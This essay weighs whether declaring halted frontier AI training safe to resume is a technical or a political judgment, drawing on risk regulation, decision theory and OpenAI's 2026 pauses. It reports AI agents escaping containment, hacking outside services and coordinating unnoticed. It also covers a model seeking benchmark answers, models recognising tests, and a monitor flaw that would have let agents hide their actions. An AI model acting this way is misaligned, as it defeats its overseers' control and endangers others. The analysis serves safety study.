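# Whether declaring frontier AI training safe to resume is a technical or a political judgment

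## What a declaration that training is safe to resume asserts

Frontier training is the training of AI models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. It usually begins with pretraining, in which a program adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts large amounts of text well. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing software or searching for information, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. During this stage, the model may run programs and use networks, so it can do damage before its release.

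Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that no one can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. They therefore argue that developers may build systems able to disempower humanity before they know how to give them safe goals. They also list dangers that do not depend on a model having its own goals, including engineered pathogens, cyberattacks, war and mass unemployment.

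Any of these worries might lead to a halt, meaning a stop to some or all frontier training. A company can halt its own work, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). A state can compel a halt. One version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* would legally require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to stop when they find them. States can also agree on a halt. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025.

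Halts also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would forgo useful AI capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets. Most proposals therefore expect the halt to end, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that their drafters have paid little attention to how it would end. Finke also surveyed older agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for winding up the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

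### Five questions in one verdict

Sooner or later someone must make a restart decision, that is, decide that halted training may resume, and on what conditions. The tests on offer are short. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Under *Coordinated Pausing*, developers resume when they reach "certain safety thresholds". The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 petition, asks for scientific consensus and public support. None of these phrases settles how confident is confident enough, or where a threshold should lie. "Safe to resume" sounds like a reading from an instrument, but it is a verdict that rests on answers to five questions:

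1. What could go wrong, and has the developer fixed the fault that caused the halt?
2. How likely is serious harm if training resumes?
3. How sure must the decision-maker be before relying on those answers?
4. What level of risk is acceptable?
5. Is resuming worth more than waiting, and for whom?

Some of the answers are factual claims, which are true or false whether or not anyone can check them. Others are value judgments about what is good, tolerable or worth its downsides, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about these. Scher and colleagues make both kinds of claim. They report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%, which is an estimate of a fact, however shaky. They then call a 10% chance unacceptable. Hardly anyone would disagree, but this is a value judgment that no measurement could have produced.

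A hypothetical restart shows how each question leads to the next. A company halts reinforcement learning after a model finds a password in a log file and uses it to rent computers outside the company. Engineers delete the password, cut the training machines off from the internet and rerun the task four hundred times without another escape. This closes the known route, but a more capable model may find one nobody has thought of. The company's reviewers put the chance of another escape during the planned run at one in five hundred, while an outside team puts it at one in fifty. Someone has to decide whether four hundred clean trials are enough or whether specialists should spend two more months trying to break the containment. Suppose the specialists do the extra testing, and both teams settle on one in five hundred. The company's directors find that risk acceptable, but the manager of a hospital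 network that an escaped model could reach does not. Each month of waiting costs the company money and delays a model that chemists want for drug research, while a rival keeps training. The hospital's patients bear part of the risk and may never benefit from the drugs.

By the end of this story everyone agrees on the probability, but they still disagree about the restart. Facts and values can't be fully separated, though. Asking what could go wrong requires choosing which harms count, and Finke expects the parties to a treaty to have different harms in mind, from extinction to unemployment. The value of waiting depends on facts such as what rivals will do. The required degree of certainty is the hardest to classify, because it concerns evidence but also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

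A developer may also restart for reasons unrelated to safety. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one company stops its frontier training and starts again if its pause does not lead others to pause. Restarting for that reason could be sensible even if training were as dangerous as before, but announcing the restart as a finding that training had become safe would be misleading.

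### Two meanings of "technical or political"

Either an expert body or a political authority might decide whether to restart training. An expert body is a panel, agency or team whose members are chosen for technical competence rather than elected. A political authority is a person or institution, such as a government or a legislature, that is entitled to bind the public and answerable to it. "Technical or political" can refer either to the kind of reasoning that settles a matter or to who has the right to decide it. Sorting the five questions into factual and value-laden ones therefore does not by itself show which institution should decide each.

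A surgeon knows far better than the patient how likely an operation is to succeed, yet the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The political philosopher David Estlund uses this comparison to illustrate what he calls the expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer that someone is entitled to rule because they know best. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, defines authority in this sense as a power to create duties for other people. Skill at estimating risks does not obviously confer such a power.

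Who has the right to decide does not settle whether the question is one of fact or of values. A legislature can let a panel of engineers set the acceptable level of risk, but the engineers are still making a value judgment. A minister may have the legal power to certify that a containment system works, but whether it works does not depend on the certification. Something similar already happens in AI testing. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) objects that evaluators engaged by AI companies judge models against risk thresholds that the companies define. Even if the evaluators' technical work is impeccable, the company has still chosen what counts as passing.

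### The 1983 split between assessing and managing risk

US regulators of toxic chemicals ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s. Agencies had to rule on substances that might cause cancer, usually on thin evidence, and industry, scientists and public-interest groups attacked the rulings. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) lists saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos among the disputed cases in its opening letter. Congress had asked for the study, known as the Red Book. Its committee considered, among other questions, whether to move the scientific work from the regulators to a separate organisation, as an industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, and a bill before Congress both proposed.

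The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management, and regulators still use the distinction. Risk assessment estimates what harm may occur and how likely it is. For a chemical, this means finding out whether it causes a disease, how the effect varies with dose and how much of it people encounter, then combining the results into a description of the risk, including the uncertainties. Risk management is the choice of what to do about the risk. The National Academies' chapter on definitions, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, states that this choice needs value judgments on "the acceptability of risk and the reasonableness of the costs of control". Scientists would supply the assessment, and the regulatory agency would manage the risk under laws Congress had passed.

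Applied to the five questions about a restart, the split puts what could go wrong and how likely it is under assessment, and how much risk is acceptable and what waiting is worth under management. The Red Book found that assessment also contains policy choices, with the effect of low doses as its main example, though people often cite it as if the split were clean.

Regulators often worry about risks between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. To estimate the risk at smaller doses, assessors fit a curve to the results and extend it downwards. Several curves fit the results about equally well but diverge at doses for which no one has data. For one carcinogenic nitrosamine, three such models gave estimates of 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion for the dose that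 would give cancer to one rat in a million, a ninetyfold range. Biology can help narrow the choice, and the committee thought most specialists would reject at least one type of curve as implausible, but several plausible ones often remain.

The committee called these scientifically plausible alternatives "inference options". It listed dozens of points in an assessment where someone has to pick one, and observed that some options are more cautious than others. For example, someone has to decide whether a benign tumour counts as evidence that a chemical causes cancer, and counting it will often make the chemical look more dangerous. A scientist may see this choice as an informed scientific judgment, while an official sees it as a decision about how protective the government should be. The committee thought that fact, experience and personal values mix in these choices and are hard to separate.

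Reviewers of an AI restart would face similar choices. They would have to extend results from weeks of testing to months of training, during which the model itself changes. They would also have to decide whether an escape attempt that the safeguards blocked counts as a failure or as proof that the safeguards work, a problem similar to that of the benign tumour. And they would have no agreed equivalent of the toxicologists' dose.

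The committee recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and policy-making, but not a separate scientific body. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that moving assessors further from policy-makers reduced the influence of policy on their work. The National Academies summary attributes the disputes mainly to sparse and uncertain knowledge, which a reorganisation would not improve. Assessors also need to know which options officials are considering, and officials need to hear how weak the evidence is. The committee proposed to maintain the distinction through written assessments that state the basis for each choice, common guidelines and independent review. The reviewers would have no veto, because under the National Academies recommendations an agency must keep the authority for its own actions even when a scientific panel finds its assessment deficient.

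### Leaving it to experts, or to elected governments

The technical and political answers to the restart question are both stronger than their opponents usually allow. The case for leaving the decision to experts is ancient, and it starts from the thought that it seems stupid to hold a vote on a matter of life and death. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the general argument that political questions have true answers, a small group knows them, and those who know should rule. This argument has some force for a restart, since few legislators could tell a sound containment test from a worthless one. Landemore and Tang also note that the US and Chinese governments each have strong incentives not to be the first to slow down. An expert panel with secure appointments might resist that pressure better than a minister could.

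Majorities boss people about too, so it isn't enough to object that experts would do so. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), found "because I know best", where it is true, a better justification than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund grants that a ruling majority is also a boss and that some bosses can be legitimate, but he objects that reasonable people do not agree on who the experts are. That objection matters a good deal in AI because well-qualified researchers differ widely on the chance of catastrophe, so whoever chose the panel of experts could come close to determining its verdict.

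One argument for letting elected governments decide is that the people who would bear the risk did not agree to it, and should at least be able to remove whoever made the decision if it goes wrong. Another is that machine-learning researchers have no special standing to judge how much danger to accept in return for new medicines or a lead over a rival country. Estlund adds that a decision can bind people without being right. A proper jury trial has moral force even when the jury errs, partly because trials tend to get things right more often than chance would, and he thinks democratic procedures work similarly. He does not claim that they are the most accurate procedures available.

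This defence is weaker for a restart than for ordinary legislation. A society can usually correct a wrong verdict or a bad law, but some of the harms that motivate a halt would leave it unable to correct the mistake. It is also hard to say which electorate should decide. A government answers to its own voters, but in Finke's view the important risks of AI development fall on all of humanity, including people in countries that train no frontier models.

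## What technical evidence can establish before a restart

Anyone deciding whether to restart training has to judge what could go wrong and how likely it is, and technical evidence should help most with these two questions. OpenAI faced this decision twice in 2026. It stopped part of its frontier training in the summer and more of it in September, and resumed both times.

### The August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. The models were working as agents, so they could use software tools as well as write text. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the agents had cooperated for months before this, seemingly without OpenAI's knowledge.

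According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes first.

A second worry concerned Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model that had no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Forlini reported that Astra had met the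 critical threshold, but OpenAI had said only that Astra did well enough in early tests to keep the possibility open. Testers find it much easier to establish a danger than to exclude one, because a model that fails to carry out an attack may just have had the wrong tools or a poor prompt.

In its 18 August statement, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environments, red-teamed them (attacked them to find weaknesses) and extended the monitoring. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, so the public apparently learned of it after it had ended. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wanted to train at a smaller scale first to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment",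 by which it means evidence that a model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. OpenAI did not say what measurement would be enough.

The evidence from August best supports a claim about monitoring coverage. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol, and for all tool use by Astra. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes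 roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. An auditor could check the coverage by listing the runs and checking whether each had a monitor.

It is harder to check whether the monitor would notice a model that was trying to avoid it. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review in 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published in October. Forlini had made a similar complaint in August about the new protocols as a whole, saying that outsiders could not easily judge whether the protocols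 were adequate without a full technical account of the July attack. OpenAI later published such an account and conceded in it that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### The September pause and the October restart

On 20 September, a model in training reached the public internet, and a chatbot service there, while working on a search task that should have given it only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), published a week after the incident, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and to red-team the system further before resuming. The company also gave up training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised what it did.

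OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. By then it had directed teams of AI agents to try to escape from the restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used its strongest models as the attackers and built offline environments for training and evaluation. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool, and OpenAI said it had fixed them. It published this account on 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart. On 4 October, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) still described OpenAI's training as paused.

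Both of the September conditions concern containment, and technical work can largely meet them. Engineers can retry the old route to confirm that it now fails. They can also disconnect the environment, which closes many other routes at once. The red-teaming result is harder to interpret. Because the agents found real faults, their failure to find more is some evidence of containment. But those faults already existed when OpenAI's earlier safety argument for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

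Software engineers can estimate how many faults remain in a system with a method borrowed from biologists who count fish. Suppose two teams search the same system independently and each finds ten faults. If eight are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5, and the teams have found twelve between them. If only two are the same, the estimate rises to fifty, and they have found eighteen. The method assumes that the teams do not share blind spots and that all the faults are about equally easy to find. Two teams of agents built on the same model could easily share blind spots, and an unusually obscure fault violates the second assumption.

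It is unclear what happened to the training run that OpenAI had held since August. BNN Bloomberg's report on the October restart refers to OpenAI's most advanced models in general and does not mention that run. OpenAI may have started it under the new controls, replaced it or shelved it. In any case, the October evidence would not have met the condition OpenAI set in August, which called for evidence about alignment, because a securely contained model can still be badly aligned.

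On 18 November, OpenAI made its containment claims more precise in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that training now takes place without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if the monitor detects a model online, and that a mechanism can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An inspector could test all of these with a network probe and a stopwatch. A comparable inspection would not show that the training is safe, because that depends on what the model does in situations the inspector did not think of.

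### Safety cases and OpenAI's guidelines

When OpenAI explained the September incident, it identified two assumptions in its safety case, that the model had no access to the live internet and that the monitor would detect any successful attempt to reach it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Its author starts with a main claim, such as that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the company, and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence or an explicit assumption. The run might be harmless because the model cannot get out, because staff would stop it in time if it did, or because it would not try, and each of these reasons needs its own evidence.

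Several moderately reliable safeguards can together support a strong safety argument, but only if they fail independently. If containment fails once in a hundred attempts and monitoring misses one escape in a hundred, the chance of an undetected escape is one in 10,000 per attempt, assuming independence. But a model that is very good at hacking may defeat both, which would make the real chance higher.

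Safety cases came to AI from older industries. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, so operators had to argue that a platform was safe instead of only complying with detailed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urges governments to encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the form of existing safety cases for deploying frontier AI. Applying the method to training is a further step, because the argument has to hold while the system changes.

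On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

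卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation should cover three areas:

- **Alignment training.** People and programs review the training data and repair tasks on which a model could earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises that it is in a test and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Engineers put several layers of security around the model, keep attacking them, and store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
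- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline, the training pauses automatically.

凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so they can undo the effects.

Another member of staff then writes a dissent report, identifying any flaws they find in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The documents next go to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company holds the leaders in charge of the training accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and the response to any incident. Internal oversight bodies can read the documents,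 and auditors should have enough access to check them. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, the company should be ready to pause every affected run at once. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, three days before training resumed. BNN Bloomberg's report on the restart mentions neither a dissent report nor a decision by the senior reviewers. Giving each reviewer a veto makes it less likely that one optimistic reviewer will let a dangerous run through, but it gives less protection if all the reviewers rely on the same misleading test results.

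A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. The dissent report seems a sensible defence against such assumptions, provided that staff feel free to dissent. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissals from OpenAI's safety staff had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped to lead the company's safety-case programme. The News International reported that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches before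 he left, blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. People who leave a company on bad terms may judge it harshly, but all four knew how OpenAI prepared such documents.

### How much a clean record proves

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three, a short calculation, shows how much such tests can prove.

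Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of failure and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect another. The chance that *n* trials all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the value of *p* at which the luck would be as rare as one in twenty, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

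*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, such a run would occur less than 5% of the time.

The imaginary company's engineers reran a task 400 times without an escape, so they can claim a failure rate below about one in 133 per trial. They would need about 30,000 clean trials to claim a rate below one in 10,000. A single failure among those 30,000 would weaken the bound to about one in 6,300. If the engineers then repaired the fault, they would strictly have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

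Even one in 10,000 may be far too high, because a training run contains many attempts. If it contains a million, the company should expect a hundred escapes at that rate. To bring the chance of any escape during the run down to one in 500, the rate per attempt would have to be about one in 500 million. Showing this by trials alone would take 1.5 billion trials, so the testers would have to make 1,500 times as many risky attempts as the run they were trying to authorise.

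These figures also depend on the trials being independent. If the 30,000 trials are three hundred tasks repeated a hundred times each, and the model behaves much the same each time, they may provide little more evidence than three hundred trials. The bound then weakens to one in a hundred. The problem is worse when agents communicate, because once one agent discovers a method, all of them can use it. The agents in the July incident had cooperated for months.

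Engineers can rule out some failures by examining a system's design instead of counting trials. For example, a computer with no internet connection will not send a message over the internet, however many times it tries. Mathematical proof can do something similar for software. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Such a proof covers every possible input, but only for the system as the mathematicians have described it. It does not cover a faulty chip, a technician who plugs in the wrong cable, or what happens when staff take the model's output, such as a piece of code, and use it outside. Arguments from design can therefore remove large parts of the risk that no feasible number of trials could rule out, and testers can then concentrate on whether the assumptions hold.

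### Why the trials may not represent the run

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are representative, but the model a restart would produce does not exist yet, so testers can only try its predecessors or an earlier stage of its training. Suppose an escape takes five steps, and the model must get all of them right. A model that manages each step one time in ten will escape about once in 100,000 attempts, and has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a single escape. If further training raises its success at each step to six in ten, it will escape about once in thirteen attempts. Trials that correctly showed escapes to be rare for the weaker model would be of almost no use for predicting how often the stronger one escapes.

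OpenAI's plan to do smaller-scale training before its largest run is a reasonable answer to this problem. Testers can examine the model at each stage before training resumes to the next, which keeps the gap between the tested model and the trained model small. They still have to extrapolate, as the Red Book's toxicologists did. But the toxicologists knew that a dose of zero adds no risk, which gave their curves a fixed point at the low-dose end, where they could not test. Testers extrapolating to a more capable model have no such point.

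A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. IANS reported that the model that reached the internet in September had inferred that its task might come from a published benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and went looking for the answer. That search was aimed at a better score, but a model with a dangerous tendency could use the same ability to hide it, by behaving well whenever it suspected a test. If it recognised nine tests in ten, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials would carry information about its behaviour elsewhere, and the bound would be one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. In practice nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, and if it recognises them all, the trials give no bound.

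The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this as a current problem. The report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It also found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report was published in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident.

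Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, can help testers notice when it treats a task as a possible test. OpenAI included such monitoring in its August measures. But Forlini pointed to research, some of it from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, in which the written reasoning did not always reflect what drove a model's actions. Korbak and colleagues mention that models of Astra's class had become harder to monitor this way, and that Korbak had worked on finding out why. Chain-of-thought monitoring seems to have become less effective just as OpenAI came to depend on it more.

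### Is the chance of catastrophe a scientific question?

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, coined the term "trans-scientific" in his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*. It describes questions that people can put in scientific terms but that science cannot in practice answer. His main example was the effect of very low doses of radiation.

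Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirem, close to the yearly exposure that regulators of the time accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Whether it does is a factual question, but a direct test would need too many animals to be practical. Chance variation easily hides so small an increase, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many animals. Weinberg put the requirement at 8 billion mice for 95% confidence and 195 million for 60%. The first figure is more than 300,000 times the size of the Red Book's largest animal study.

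Weinberg's second example is closer to a restart. He suggested that measuring the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident directly might require building a thousand reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Engineers can instead calculate the chance by listing the ways a reactor could fail and combining the failure rates of its parts. Weinberg doubted such calculations because no one can prove that the list is complete. OpenAI's red-teaming agents illustrated this problem when they found several faults that no one had listed.

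Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is trans-scientific depends on which part of it is meant. For a model that escapes, the probability combines the chance that the model attempts something harmful, the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it, and the chance that the rest of the world cannot contain the damage. Researchers can already collect evidence on the first two. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI had by October told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that recorded how many attempts its agents made could turn such incidents into rates. The International AI Safety Report describes problems that mostly affect the measurement of these first two chances. Tests that models cannot tell from real work, or better ways to read a model's internal activity, would reduce those problems. Both chances are hard to measure so far, but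 it is too early to conclude that they cannot be measured.

The last part, by contrast, fits Weinberg's definition well. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a global catastrophe, and nobody would be left to record one that caused human extinction. Small incidents provide limited evidence, because the few organisations that an agent has intruded on may cope in ways that a whole society under attack could not. The probability of catastrophe also depends on what governments and companies do after an escape, and the estimate itself may influence their decisions. Finally, a new generation of models arrives within months, whereas the mice in Weinberg's experiment would have been the same animals throughout.

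Experience can make a trans-scientific question, one that can be stated in scientific terms but not answered by science, answerable. Operators have now run nuclear reactors for well over 10,000 reactor-years, and the meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have given engineers a rough idea of how often reactors fail badly. That knowledge came from accidents that societies survived, but people would want to know how likely the worst AI outcomes are before the first accident.

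Without such data, experts can still give probabilities, but more discussion does not seem to bring their estimates closer. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, specialists in AI risk gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with rewards for persuading each other, and hardly changed their estimates. These estimates may contain real insight, and a decision-maker would be foolish to ignore them, but they are still judgments. If a panel multiplied one of them by a measured rate of containment failure, the result would be no more reliable than the judgment. Weinberg thought that scientists have a duty to tell the public honestly where the science ends. Before a restart, that would mean reporting the measured rate and the judgment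 separately.

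## How much evidence is enough

After a panel reports a measured failure rate and a separate judgment about catastrophe, someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to resume training. Leaving that decision to scientists may not make it purely technical. Scientists decide every day whether to believe a result, but philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether they can do even that without making value judgments.

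### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. "Qua" means "in the role of", and his claim was that values enter through the scientist's own work as well as through the choice of what to study. The argument has four steps:

1. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
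3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
4. How bad an error would be is an ethical matter, so accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment.

The first step is the least controversial. The philosopher Heather Douglas explains in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (2009) that testing a hypothesis always leaves a gap between the evidence and the theory. Thirty thousand clean trials do not rule out an escape on the next one. For the third step, Rudner argued that a factory inspector checking whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much stronger evidence than one checking whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

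The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence, together with the harm that the error would do. A restart decision can be wrong because it resumes training when it is unsafe, or because it continues the halt when training would have been safe. With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter standard of proof makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

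Scientists often decide by convention how much evidence is enough. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that listed the usual significance levels as 5%, 1% and 0.3%, with the comment that there was "nothing sacred" about them. The rule of three depends on such a convention, because it accepts a one-in-twenty chance of being misled. If a tester accepts only one in a hundred, 3/*n* becomes about 4.6/*n*, and the imaginary company's same 400 clean trials support a failure rate below one in 87 instead of one in 133. No further experiment could show which figure the company ought to use.

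### A threshold from two losses

The third step can be stated exactly. Let *p* be the probability that resuming is unsafe, meaning that the planned run would cause the serious harm people fear. Let *L* be the loss if training resumes and is unsafe, and *D* the loss if the halt continues although training would have been safe. For simplicity, the loss from either correct decision is zero.

| | Training is unsafe (probability *p*) | Training is safe (probability 1 − *p*) |
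|---|---|---|
| Resume | *L* | 0 |
| Hold back | 0 | *D* |

On average, resuming loses *pL* and holding back loses (1 − *p*)*D*. A decision-maker who wants the smaller average loss should resume only if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*.

Adding *pD* to both sides gives *p*(*D* + *L*) < *D*, and therefore

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the standard of proof. It depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so decision-makers can set it by judging how many times worse a catastrophe would be than a needless delay, without assigning a monetary value to the catastrophe.

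Suppose two officials both believe a report that puts the chance that resuming is unsafe at 2%. (All figures here are invented.) The first official thinks the harm would be nine times as bad as a needless delay, so *D* = 1 and *L* = 9. Her threshold is 1/10, or 10%, so she resumes. The second thinks the harm would be 999 times as bad. His threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, so he waits. Both calculate an expected loss of 0.98 from waiting, but for resuming she calculates 0.18 and he calculates 19.98. Neither has made a mistake, and more data about the model would not necessarily lead them to agree.

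The rule also shows when a disagreement between experts matters. The imaginary company's reviewers initially put the chance of an escape at 0.2%, and the outside team put it at 2%. If any escape counts as unsafe, the first official would resume on either estimate and the second would not resume on either. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the threshold lies between 0.2% and 2%. A panel that spent months narrowing the gap without knowing the threshold could be wasting its time.

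How much testing is worthwhile also depends on the losses. A perfect test would prevent both errors, so it is worth at most the expected loss of the best decision available without it. If the loss from a needless halt is 1, that expected loss is 0.18 for the first official and 0.98 for the second. The second official should therefore be willing to accept about five times as much expense or delay to find out the truth.

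All this assumes that average loss is the right thing to minimise. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed another criterion, minimax, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If *L* is greater than *D*, minimax always says to hold back, even if the chance of harm is one in a billion. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that minimax treats nature as an opponent who wants the experimenter to lose. He still thought extreme caution is sometimes wise, but admitted that he could not say when. Harm that a society could never undo seems a good candidate, but minimax would forbid any restart while such harm remained possible, so it cannot help anyone choose between more and less dangerous restart plans. Setting the values of *D* and *L* is a separate problem, as is choosing a numerical limit on tolerable risk.

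### Can the experts report a probability and stop there?

Jeffrey, arguing mainly against Rudner, agreed that nobody can accept a hypothesis without weighing the consequences of error. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who reports only whether the batch is safe will therefore fail either the doctor or the vet, but both can use a probability to make their own decisions.

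Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which might also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. The objection matters for a restart because an official relies on the reported probability. If her threshold is a 1% risk and she is told the risk is 0.2% when the evidence supports 2%, she will resume training when she should have waited.

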